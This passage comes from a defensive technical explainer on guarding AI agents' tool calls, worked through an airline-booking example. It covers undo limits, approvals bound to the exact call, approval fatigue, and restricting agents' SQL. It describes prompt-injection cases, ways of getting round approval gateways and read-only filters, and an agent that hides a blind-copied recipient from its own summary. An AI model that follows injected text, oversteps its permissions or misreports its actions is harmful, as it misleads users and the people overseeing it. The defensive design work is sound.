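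The hour's delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. As soon as the agent marks R-5113 for cancellation, the airline should send u-204 a message with a link to stop the cancellation.

Checking the price first can prevent some of these mistakes. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip €100 over budget, and the agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. A read-only quote would have revealed the problem before either purchase, and with temporary holds the agent could have let both bookings lapse. Checking first does not work for every task. An agent that negotiates a price, for example, has to make an offer before it can find out how the other side will respond.

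Undoing a call can be a mistake if nobody knows whether the call worked. Suppose the airline requests a $420 refund and the connection drops before the payment company replies. Repeating the request could refund u-204 twice, while reversing the refund could take $420 from a customer who never received it. The payment tool therefore needs a way to look up the outcome, or an identifier that lets it detect a repeated request.

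An undo feature should also make its limits clear. TaskVM, a system described in *Task-State Governance* (2026), shows users a preview before a rollback and marks the effects it cannot reverse automatically.

### When a snapshot erases a colleague's work

Restoring a snapshot can cause new damage if someone else has changed the data since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit tool change a file, simulated a later edit by a colleague, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's change:

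| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Stops | Only the agent's edit removed |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | Stops | Stops |

A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, so it can separate the two sets of changes unless they overlap. Each result was the same for all four test files.

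A database test shows why comparing the result with the starting state is not enough. A tool created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the new row.

A documented undo command can also fail. In Git, which tracks versions of files, the usual command for undoing a commit worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under different conditions, which may explain the difference. Still, it would be unsafe to label closing a tab as reversible.

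For the airline, suppose the agent moves u-204 to seat 22A by mistake, and a staff member then adds a wheelchair request to the booking. Restoring the whole saved booking would remove that request. A safer undo changes one field and first checks that nobody has altered it:

```text
set the seat of R-5113 to 14C
only if the seat is still 22A
```

Waghmare and Sufi tested a conditional update of this kind in a database. It restored the old value and left later changes to other rows alone. If someone had since changed the same row, it did nothing, and a person would have to decide which value was right. They made all the changes one after another, so the tests do not show what happens if someone saves a change while the undo is running.

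## Asking for confirmation, and making the approval binding

The airline may not be able to restore R-5113 after cancelling it, so u-204 should approve the cancellation before it runs. The easiest way is to tell the model to ask first. Summer Yue did that with OpenClaw, and the agent deleted her email anyway. An agent that does ask may accept an answer from the wrong person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

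The alternative, which OpenClaw lacked, is an enforcement point that holds the call until an approval arrives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

### Holding the call

For the cancellation of R-5113, the procedure has five steps:

1. The tool server checks that u-204 owns the booking and that the approved intent allows the cancellation. It then stores the call with its exact arguments, without running it.
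2. Ordinary code writes a confirmation request from the stored call and the reservation database.
3. u-204 approves or declines on a page that the airline sends straight to the customer's phone. The agent can neither read that page nor write to it.
4. The server checks that the approval is valid and that neither the call nor the booking has changed.
5. The server marks the approval as used and runs the stored call once.

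The confirmation could read:

```text
Cancel your flight to Lisbon on Friday, December 11 (R-5113)?
Refund: $420, to the card you paid with.
Your seat goes back on sale at once. We may not be able to restore it.
```

The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

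The checks in step 1 come first because an approval, like an approved intent, must not give the agent new authority. If the hotel's email leads the agent to ask to cancel R-7040, the server should refuse without asking u-204, who has no right to approve the cancellation. *Agenra* also requires a protected call to have both the ordinary permission and an approval for that exact call.

Step 3 rules out a "yes" typed in the chat, because that answer passes through the runtime and the model then has to work out which question the "yes" answers.

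Step 4 has to cover the booking as well as the call. If a staff member moves R-5113 to Tuesday after u-204 has approved the call, its arguments stay the same but it would now cancel a different flight. The server can store the booking's version number with the call and refuse to run it if the number has changed.

### Binding the approval to one exact call

An approval that covers only "the agent" or "this session" could go to a different call from the one the customer saw. To prevent this, the server computes a digest of the stored call:

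```json
{
  "tool": "cancel_reservation",
  "version": "1.4",
  "arguments": { "refund_usd": 420, "reservation_id": "R-5113" }
}
```

Suppose the digest is `6be2...0c`. The server puts it in an approval record:

```json
{
  "approval": "apr-52",
  "call_sha256": "6be2...0c",
  "user": "u-204",
  "session": "s-77",
  "nonce": "Vq3x...8A",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T10:06:12Z"
}
```

The nonce is a random number that the server accepts only once. u-204's phone signs a hash of this record with a passkey, a private key that stays on the phone. The customer unlocks the key with a fingerprint or PIN.

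As with log records, the server must write the fields and their names in a fixed format before hashing. If it joined only the values, a refund of 42 followed by the nonce 07 would give the same text as a refund of 420 followed by the nonce 7.

Now suppose that u-204 approves, and text in the hotel's email then leads the agent to send the call again with a refund of $4,200. The server compares the digests:

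```text
approved:  cancel_reservation 1.4, R-5113, $420    6be2...0c
received:  cancel_reservation 1.4, R-5113, $4,200  f317...a9
result:    digests differ, so refuse and run nothing
```

The limit in int-310 would also block this refund, but the digest blocks it even if the program that wrote the intent omitted the limit. A server can avoid the comparison by running its stored copy and ignoring any arguments the agent sends later. Neither method helps if the agent initially asks for $4,200. The digest then matches, and the refund depends on whether u-204 notices the amount on the confirmation page.

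An approval must also work only once. In *Agenra*, a call uses up its approval even if the tool fails, so an agent needs a new approval to retry. The server must keep its record of used nonces after a restart. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a program that checks requests from coding agents and saves each nonce to disk before accepting the request.

The passkey fixes a weakness of the earlier aiAuthZ gateway, which held a copy of each user's key and could have forged messages. Here the airline holds only the public key, so it can verify u-204's signature but not produce one. An outsider can also check the signature if u-204 later denies the cancellation. Like a signed mandate, the signature does not prove that the customer read the page. The phone also doesn't display what it signs, so a page could show one call and have the phone sign another.

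### What binding prevented in tests

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway of this kind, called Agent Step-Up, and attacked it alongside weaker designs. Changing the arguments after approval or reusing an old approval worked every time when approvals were tied only to a run or a session, but never against Agent Step-Up. The extra processing took a few milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a person needs to read the request.

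The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove that the gateway runs a call only if the person approved it. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the facts that trusted code displays, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the real user can register the first passkey.
- The approval page shows the same call that it asks the phone to sign.

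If any one of them fails, Tamarin finds an attack. For example, an agent that could register the first passkey could approve its own calls.

Existing runtimes bind approvals much less tightly. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes and could measure binding in eight. In four of those eight, the call could still change after a person had approved it. In five of the ten, an approved call ran twice if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run. These results describe the approval features as documented, and a careful developer can add the missing checks. But most of the faults would not show up in ordinary use, so developers have to test for them.

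### The European payment rule and a proposal for agents

European payment law has required this kind of binding, called dynamic linking, for years. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of Regulation 2018/389, requires a payment company to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to make the authentication code specific to both. A thief who intercepts a code for a $420 payment to the airline therefore can't use it to send $4,200 to someone else. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the requirement applies to remote electronic payments.

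An approval that covers only the amount and the recipient is often not enough for an agent's tool call. The effect of a cancellation also depends on which booking it cancels, and the effect of an email depends on its text and attachments. The digest therefore has to cover every argument.

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes a similar rule for agents, called execution finality. A tool call stays a "candidate act", with no effect, until the component that would run it has checked an authorization for that exact call. The component recomputes the digest of the arguments just before running the call and uses up the authorization. In one of the draft's examples, an authorization for a refund of 12.00 must not work for 1,200.00. Every other route to the same effect, such as a command line or a browser, must apply the same check or be unable to produce the effect.

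This is an individual Internet-Draft by an independent inventor, not an IETF standard. The August 2026 version expires on February 28, 2027. The draft has the server use up the authorization and run the tool in a single indivisible step, which is harder than its pseudocode suggests. A server can do this within its own database, but not with an outside payment company. The server should therefore mark the approval as used before it requests the refund, and look up the outcome if no reply arrives.

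### How MCP pauses a call for an answer

Since July 2026, MCP has had a standard way for a tool server to stop partway through a call and ask for something. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. In simplified form, the airline's server could return:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
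  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "url",
        "message": "Please confirm this cancellation on our website.",
        "url": "https://airline.example/approve/apr-52"
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJh...Zw"
}
```

The `requestState` field holds whatever the server needs in order to continue. The client returns it unchanged, so any copy of the server can handle the retry. But the state passes through the client, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore tells servers to treat it as something an attacker may have altered. When the retry arrives, the airline's server has to check that:

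- nobody has changed the state, which the server can establish with an HMAC;
- the user in the verified token is the user in the state;
- the state has not expired;
- the call is the one that the server paused, according to a digest of its main parameters;
- nobody has used this approval before.

The protocol requires the first check whenever the state affects authorization, and recommends the next three. These checks limit replay but do not prevent it, so a server that must accept each state only once has to enforce that separately. In practice, all copies of the server need to share a record, although the pattern was meant to make shared storage unnecessary. The airline needs that record because, as TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out, resuming a call means sending it again, and a client with a bad connection may send it twice.

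An answer in the retry does not prove that a person gave it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes how MCP's official Ruby client answers these requests through code that the developer has registered, then repeats the call automatically. That code could show u-204 a dialog, or it could accept without asking anyone. The example above therefore sends the customer to a web page, a mode that Model Context Protocol designed for payments and credentials because it bypasses the client. When the retry arrives, the server checks its own records for u-204's signature on apr-52 and ignores the client's claim that the customer agreed.

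### How carefully people read approval requests

All of this protects u-204 only if u-204 reads the request, and most evidence suggests that people soon stop reading. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

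Anthropic also measured attention more directly. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The same commands went to auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 89% of them, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than usual, but the gap between them and the classifier is too large for that to explain all of it.

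The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Even after Apollo Research, a safety company, helped strengthen the classifier, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

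A sandbox also reduces prompts, by confining the agent to a space where its commands can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox would not help with R-5113, because that call is meant to change something outside it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the confirmation prompt gave the user too little information. One prompt showed only the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code is in that file.

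Letting users write their own rules in advance may not help. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people asked to approve each action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. People who wrote rules beforehand allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules still sent to them for approval. The two figures cover different mixes of actions, so they don't show that writing rules made people less careful. But in an analysis of the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than approving each action did.

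### What the request should show

Better information does improve decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv` and then ask to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

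Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

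Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, although stating the effect did save time. Stating the effect did not help when a violation depended on a chain of steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either display. Reviewers who expect half the requests to be unsafe are also more alert than a customer who sees one bad request in a thousand.

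A misleading summary may leave the reader worse off than no summary. Hossain and colleagues generate their summaries from recorded events and link to the evidence, but the program behind them detected only 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A summary that the agent writes is much riskier. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a report to the user's boss, secretly blind-copies an outside address, and leaves the copy out of its own description.

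In a test with no human participants, 15 language models acting as automatic approvers saw both versions of this request. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw a card that ordinary code had generated from the call. Across all the attacks in the test, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

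The agent's explanation can undo this benefit even when it appears next to the facts. In another test, Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks with a false explanation succeeded 54% of the time, whether or not the trusted card was shown. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The airline should therefore leave the agent's text off u-204's confirmation page, since three lines from the database are enough.

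Confirmation is harder in coding tools because users may not understand a raw command. Tencent's CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In the framework's example, the explanation says that a backup command will not modify the database. If a model writes that explanation, nobody should rely on it without checking the command.

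### Approving several calls at once

If u-204 wants to cancel six bookings, six separate confirmation requests would be tedious, and the last few would get little attention. A single request can cover all six if it lists each booking and refund and the digest covers the whole list. The server then runs exactly those six calls, each once.

The European payment rule is looser for batches. It requires the code to be specific to the total amount and to the payees, which would not stop someone from swapping the amounts between two payees, whereas a digest of the full list would.

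An open-ended approval, such as "allow similar actions", is more dangerous because it covers calls that do not exist yet. In Agent Step-Up, the gateway writes the terms, and the user signs them together with the first call. Every argument stays fixed except a capped amount and short free text, and the recipient can never change. The approval also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total, and it applies to only one tool in one session.

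Agents can exploit thresholds too. If the airline requires confirmation only for refunds above $200, an agent could issue three refunds of $140 without it. Agent Step-Up adds up a user's recent actions and by default asks for confirmation again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

### Step-up authentication and a second approver

u-204 has already logged in, and for a small refund to the original card, a tap on the confirmation page may be enough. Step-up authentication asks for fresh proof of identity when the risk is higher, for instance if the agent wants to send the refund to a new bank account.

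The agent must not have access to whatever the customer uses to prove approval. A passkey on the computer where the agent runs adds little protection if the agent can use it. A six-digit code that the customer types into the chat is also weak, because it isn't tied to a specific call, so a compromised agent can use it to approve a different one. In the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, confirming on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. A separate phone should still help if an attacker takes over that machine.

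For the riskiest actions, the airline can require approval from two people. If an employee asks an agent to refund $4,200, a second employee has to approve the same digest before the refund runs. The server must check that the two accounts belong to different people, and it should show each of them the facts from the database instead of a colleague's summary.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents is a weak safeguard if they rely on the same information. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, two agents correctly distrusted an email supposedly from their owner, but then tried to verify the owner's identity by asking a Discord account that the attacker might also have controlled.

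### When nobody answers

If u-204 doesn't answer, the request should expire and the booking should stay as it is. Das's draft has the same rule for payments made through voice agents, where a timeout must not result in a charge. IMDA recommends refusing by default when human supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval rule covers.

The agent that rebooks passengers at night would be useless if it refused everything. The airline can add advance approvals to the agent's existing rule, such as one for free moves to the next flight with empty seats. If a passenger needs a hotel that costs more than the rule allows, the agent saves the request and continues with the next passenger. In the morning, the server has to check the price and the room again before it asks anyone to approve the request.

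Saved requests can pile up, and an attacker can cause this on purpose. Kodathala and colleagues could test the defences against this in seven of ten runtimes, and none of the seven limited the number of requests. Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after three refusals. Flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials that simulated an approver growing tired.

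### Asking rarely or asking often

Asking often is useful because no list of dangerous actions is complete and, as the invoice example shows, a harmful step can look routine. Agents that consulted the simulated user in AuthorizationBench also overstepped less often (14.0% of runs against 21.6%), though consulting may not be the cause. A person who sees every step may also notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which a classifier looking for dangerous commands may miss.

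In the fatigue results, testers who had already answered 50 prompts approved about 95% of dangerous commands, so asking about everything gives very little protection against them. Asking less often helps but isn't enough alone, since testers approved about 83% even early in a session. The information shown in a request probably matters at least as much as the number of requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the plan rejections may be matters of taste.

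Government guidance also favours a limited set of approval points. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as actions that need approval. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, and this review would have stopped the insider in their example of the patching agent. IMDA's approval points are high-stakes and irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves. It recommends keeping approval requests short and having the approver write a justification when the risk is high.

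IMDA also advises organizations to track how often people reject requests and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate could mean that people are not reading the requests or that the agent rarely asks for anything wrong. The airline could check which is true of its own staff by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that they should refuse, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

The airline should ask customers for confirmation before cancellations, refunds and any message that sends personal data to an outsider. It should not ask before looking up a fare or making a seat change that the agent can reverse. The ownership check and the approved intent still apply to those calls, and they work equally well however many calls the agent makes.

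## Keeping the model from writing its own backend queries

The airline's server can write a clear confirmation page for u-204 because developers fixed the meaning of `cancel_reservation` and its two arguments in advance. Suppose they had instead given the agent a tool that accepts any SQL, the language in which programs read and change most business databases. The same cancellation could then look like this:

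```json
{
  "name": "run_sql",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 'R-5113'"
  }
}
```

The agent now calls the same tool, `run_sql`, whether it looks up a fare, cancels a booking or deletes the customer table, so an approved intent that lists `run_sql` permits everything `svc-agent` may do in the database. The $420 limit no longer has a field to apply to. The server can still bind an approval to the exact text of the query, but few customers could tell from the SQL what they were approving.

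Other open-ended tools have the same problem:

| Tool accepts | What one permitted tool contains | Narrower replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Any SQL | Every operation the database account allows | A prewritten query with a few values |
| Any shell command | Every program the operating-system account can run | One fixed program, with its arguments passed separately |
| Any GraphQL query (a query language for web services) | Every read and change the service offers to that credential | A stored query that the model selects by name |
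| Any URL | Every address the server can reach, including internal ones | A list of permitted sites, with the address built by code |

### How much the database account allows

In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases. They compared the permissions requested in each server's setup instructions with the kinds of SQL statement in its code. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions requested more than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven servers requested root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of those contained only statements that read or add rows.

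The comparison leaves out queries that arrive only at run time, so it may understate the permissions a server needs if it passes on SQL written by the model. But broad permissions are also most dangerous on such a server. In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave an analytics server an administrator's credential, although it was only meant to read data. Hostile text in the agent's input led the server to delete a table of names and email addresses. The database's log recorded the deletion as an ordinary operation by an authorized account.

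### Why parameter binding does not help

The standard cure for SQL injection is parameter binding, in which a developer writes the statement with a placeholder for the visitor's text:

```sql
SELECT * FROM reservations WHERE id = $1
```

The program sends the SQL statement and the value to the database separately. If a visitor types SQL instead of a reservation number, the database treats it as a reservation number and finds no matching booking.

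This works only if someone trustworthy wrote the statement. When the model writes all of it, the hotel's email can influence the command itself, and binding its values doesn't prevent this. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because the model translates instructions written in plain language. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, lists parameterized queries among its countermeasures, but such queries protect only the values in a statement whose form is already fixed.

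### Telling the model which queries are forbidden

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) were the first to study this problem, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a chatbot for a job site with LangChain, a software library that connects models to other programs, and gave it full access to the site's database. With the library's default prompt, the chatbot would change or disclose anything in the database if a visitor asked in plain English.

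The researchers then added prompt rules against changing data or reading other users' data. With GPT-3.5, they found an attack on each rule that succeeded in all 30 attempts, and both attacks also worked on the six other models they tested. In another attack, they hid an instruction in a job posting. When a different visitor asked an ordinary question about the postings, the chatbot read the instruction and changed a user's email address.

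Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also break rules in the prompt, even without an attacker. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, gave models ordinary questions together with a list of the columns and operations that the user's role permitted. The models had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table shows how often they wrote SQL that broke the policy, on three sets of databases of increasing complexity:

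| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |

Part of the increase probably comes from the mix of questions, since models should refuse 47% of them in the Spider set and 76% in LiveSQLBench. But violations also became more common as queries combined more tables. Sometimes a model reasoned correctly about the policy and still wrote a forbidden query. The latest models may do better, but even a low error rate is a problem when one query can return a whole table. Fei and Yang also conclude that the database should keep enforcing the policy.

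### Defences from strictest to loosest

| Defence | What the model controls | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Query template | A few typed values | A wrong value of the right type |
| Restricted query language | A combination of listed fields and filters | A harmful combination that the language permits |
| Parser with an allowlist | The text of a statement | A harmful statement that the parser misjudges |
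| Read-only role on a replica | Any read that the role permits | Disclosure of whatever the role can read |
| Row-level security | Any statement, but only on permitted rows | Misuse of the user's own rows |
| Row, time and cost limits | Any statement up to a certain size | A small but harmful statement |

The airline can combine these. For example, a read-only role limits the damage if a parser lets a dangerous statement through.

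### Query templates

In a query template, a developer writes the statement and the model supplies only typed values. Here is the unsafe tool, followed by the airline's template:

```text
tool: run_sql
  from the model:   query = any text
  statement:        whatever the model wrote

tool: cancel_reservation
  from the model:   $1 = reservation_id, "R-" and four digits
                    $2 = refund_usd, a number of 0 or more
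  from the server:  $3 = sub claim of the verified token
  statement:
    UPDATE reservations
    SET status = 'cancelled', refund_due_usd = $2
    WHERE id = $1
      AND owner = $3
      AND status = 'booked'
      AND refundable_usd >= $2
```

The two tools respond differently to the same attempts, assuming that `svc-agent` may change any reservation:

| What the model attempts | `run_sql` | `cancel_reservation` |
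|---|---|---|
| Cancel R-5113 and refund $420 | Runs | Runs |
| Cancel R-7040, which u-311 owns | Runs | Changes nothing |
| Cancel R-5113 and refund $4,200 | Runs | Changes nothing |
| Cancel every reservation | Runs | The model has no way to request it |
| Cancel R-5120, u-204's other flight | Runs | Runs |

The last row is the reason the airline still needs the approved intent.

*AuthServices*, part of Google's MCP Toolbox documentation, calls a value like `$3` an authenticated parameter. The server takes it from the user's verified identity token and replaces any value the caller supplied. An example in *Generic OIDC Auth* fills in a query's `user_id` from the token's `sub` claim.

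A value can have the right type and still be too broad. An example tool in *mcp toolbox* searches for hotels whose name contains a string supplied by the model. An empty string would return every hotel, because every name contains it. This is harmless for hotels, but the same template on the customer table would list every customer. The airline should require an exact match or a minimum length.

Placeholders also can't stand for table or column names. If the model chooses how to sort a list, the code should map each permitted choice to a column name. Pasting the model's answer into the statement would make SQL injection possible again.

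Templates can also make agents more accurate. Bogliolo (2026), in *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*, gave four small models 17 customer-service tasks on a sample film-rental database, using three different sets of tools:

| Tools | Mean score | Fully correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| One tool that runs any SQL | 0.666 | 33% |
| Five tools built around business tasks, such as summarizing a customer's account | 0.939 | 85% |
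| Four simple tools that mirror the tables | 0.605 | 31% |

The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably write better SQL. Bogliolo also developed the framework behind the templates, so the business tools may suit these tasks unusually well. The four simple tools did poorly, which shows that templates help only if they match what people ask for.

When no template fits, Bogliolo suggests sending the request to an engineer, who writes and reviews a new one. The first customer has to wait, but the agent can serve later customers with the same kind of request immediately. As a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, Bogliolo expects templates to cover about 95% of routine requests.

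### A restricted query language

If the airline would need hundreds of templates, for instance for its sales reports, it can define a small language of its own. The model could then send:

```json
{
  "count": "cancellations",
  "group_by": "route",
  "from": "2026-11-01",
  "to": "2026-11-30"
}
```

Ordinary code checks every field against a list and then writes the SQL. The model can combine measures, groupings and dates in ways nobody anticipated, but it can't request a deletion because the language can't express one. The developers have to consider which combinations are harmful. For example, a count of cancellations by route is safe to share, but breaking it down further by date and passenger's birth year may describe one person.

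A related method restricts the model while it writes SQL. Before the model adds each token, a program rules out any that a grammar does not allow. With *GRID* (2026), a model in a read-only role cannot produce a delete statement. But *GRID* also proves that such a left-to-right filter cannot enforce every rule about columns. One difficulty is that an SQL query usually names its columns before the tables they come from. Rules that the filter cannot enforce must be checked on the finished statement.

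Column rules can also depend on how a query uses a column. In an example from *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026), a query may average salaries but not list them. This allows useful questions that banning the column would block.

These filters run alongside the model, so a statement may reach the tool server without passing through one. The server still has to check every statement it receives.

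### Why "begins with SELECT" does not mean read-only

Many tool servers let the model write SQL and check the text before running it. The crudest check is that the text begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data. This is unreliable for several reasons:

- One text can contain several statements, and only the first has to begin with SELECT.
- A SELECT statement can call functions, some of which change data, read files on the server or close other users' connections.
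- In some databases, a form of SELECT creates a new table.

OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a published MCP server whose read-only mode relied on this check. Because the server accepted several statements at once, its users' databases were open to attacks, including some that could make the databases unavailable.

A list of forbidden statements is better, but it is easy to leave something out. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions with SQL and lists nine kinds of statement that the agent's guardrails block, such as insert, delete and drop. The list omits statements that grant permissions or run stored procedures. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that an incomplete list of this kind in one of Amazon's Postgres servers could let an attacker change data despite the read-only setting. Amazon fixed the list in version 1.1.7.

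An allowlist is safer because the server refuses whatever its developers did not foresee. A careful version works as follows:

1. A parser turns the text into a tree of its parts, using the same rules as the database.
2. The server refuses the text unless it contains exactly one statement of a permitted form.
3. It looks up every table and column in the tree, including those in nested queries, and refuses any that are not on the list.
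4. It does the same for every function.
5. It writes new SQL from the tree and runs that instead of the model's text, so that nothing the parser overlooked can reach the database.

Restricting a model's queries is hard to get right, even with a parser and an allowlist. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for the Postgres database, has a restricted mode that uses both. Forkast advises operators not to rely on this mode as a security boundary, and to use a database role that cannot read the server's files.

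### A read-only role on a replica

A database role is an account with its own set of permissions. If the agent's role has read-only access to certain tables, the database refuses every direct change to them, however the model words the statement. AWS calls a role with minimal permissions the strongest control against the fault in its server.

A read-only setting that the tool server switches on for each query is weaker, as the first Postgres server for MCP showed. Anthropic published that server in November 2024 as a reference implementation for other developers. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server ran the model's text for each query inside a read-only transaction, then cancelled the transaction. But the text could contain several statements. One could end the transaction early, and those after it ran with all the permissions of the database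 account.

A restricted role would have blocked the unauthorized changes, but it would not have fixed a second fault. The server reused its connections, so one caller could change a connection's settings and disrupt the next caller's queries. The patch fixed both problems by sending the text in a form that allows only one statement and closing the connection after every call.

A researcher had reported the fault eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the code in May and archived the project, but did not publish the fix as a new package. In August, developers were still downloading the faulty package about 21,000 times a week.

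Running the agent's queries on a replica, a continuously updated copy of the main database, adds protection because a slow query then slows the replica rather than the booking system. The replica still contains the same personal data, though, and may be a few seconds behind.

The database also can't distinguish between programs that share a role. Ma and colleagues think giving each server its own minimal account is a strong solution but takes coordination to set up. Their own program, MAP, runs on the database's host. It sets a ceiling for each server process (reading, writing or administration) and blocks any statement above it before the statement reaches the database. In tests, this added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut median throughput by 13.6%. MAP does not check which tables or rows a permitted statement reads.

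### Row-level security

A read-only role that can read the reservations table can read everyone's reservations. Row-level security narrows this to particular rows. As *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes it, the database adds a condition to every query without any action by the person or program that wrote it. The airline's policy could be:

```sql
CREATE POLICY own_bookings ON reservations
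USING (owner = current_setting('app.user_id'));
```

Before each query, the tool server sets `app.user_id` to the `sub` claim of the verified token. If the user is u-204, a query for all reservations then returns only R-5113 and R-5120.

This version works for query templates but not for free SQL. In Postgres, a statement can change such a setting, so a model that writes its own SQL could set `app.user_id` to u-311 and read that customer's bookings. With free SQL, the user's identity has to come from something the statement can't alter, such as a separate database login for each user.

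The database also has to receive the user's identity. Oracle A-Team's *end to end identity propagation for oracle database tools mcp server* describes a server that passes the verified user's identity and roles into the database session, where access rules can use them.

Where a database lacks row-level security, trusted code can rewrite the query. Pedro and colleagues replaced each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that returned only the current user's rows. This rewriting took an average of 1.87 milliseconds. *Data Flow Control* (2026) describes a more general rewriting program that works with any database and removes results that break a policy.

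No single defence stopped every attack that Pedro and colleagues tried. A restricted database role prevented unauthorized changes, and rewriting the queries prevented the chatbot from reading other users' data. Neither stopped text stored in the database from altering the chatbot's answers. A second model that screened the query results did, but an attacker might mislead that model too. Query templates are also vulnerable to this attack, since their results can contain hostile text.

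### The Supabase case

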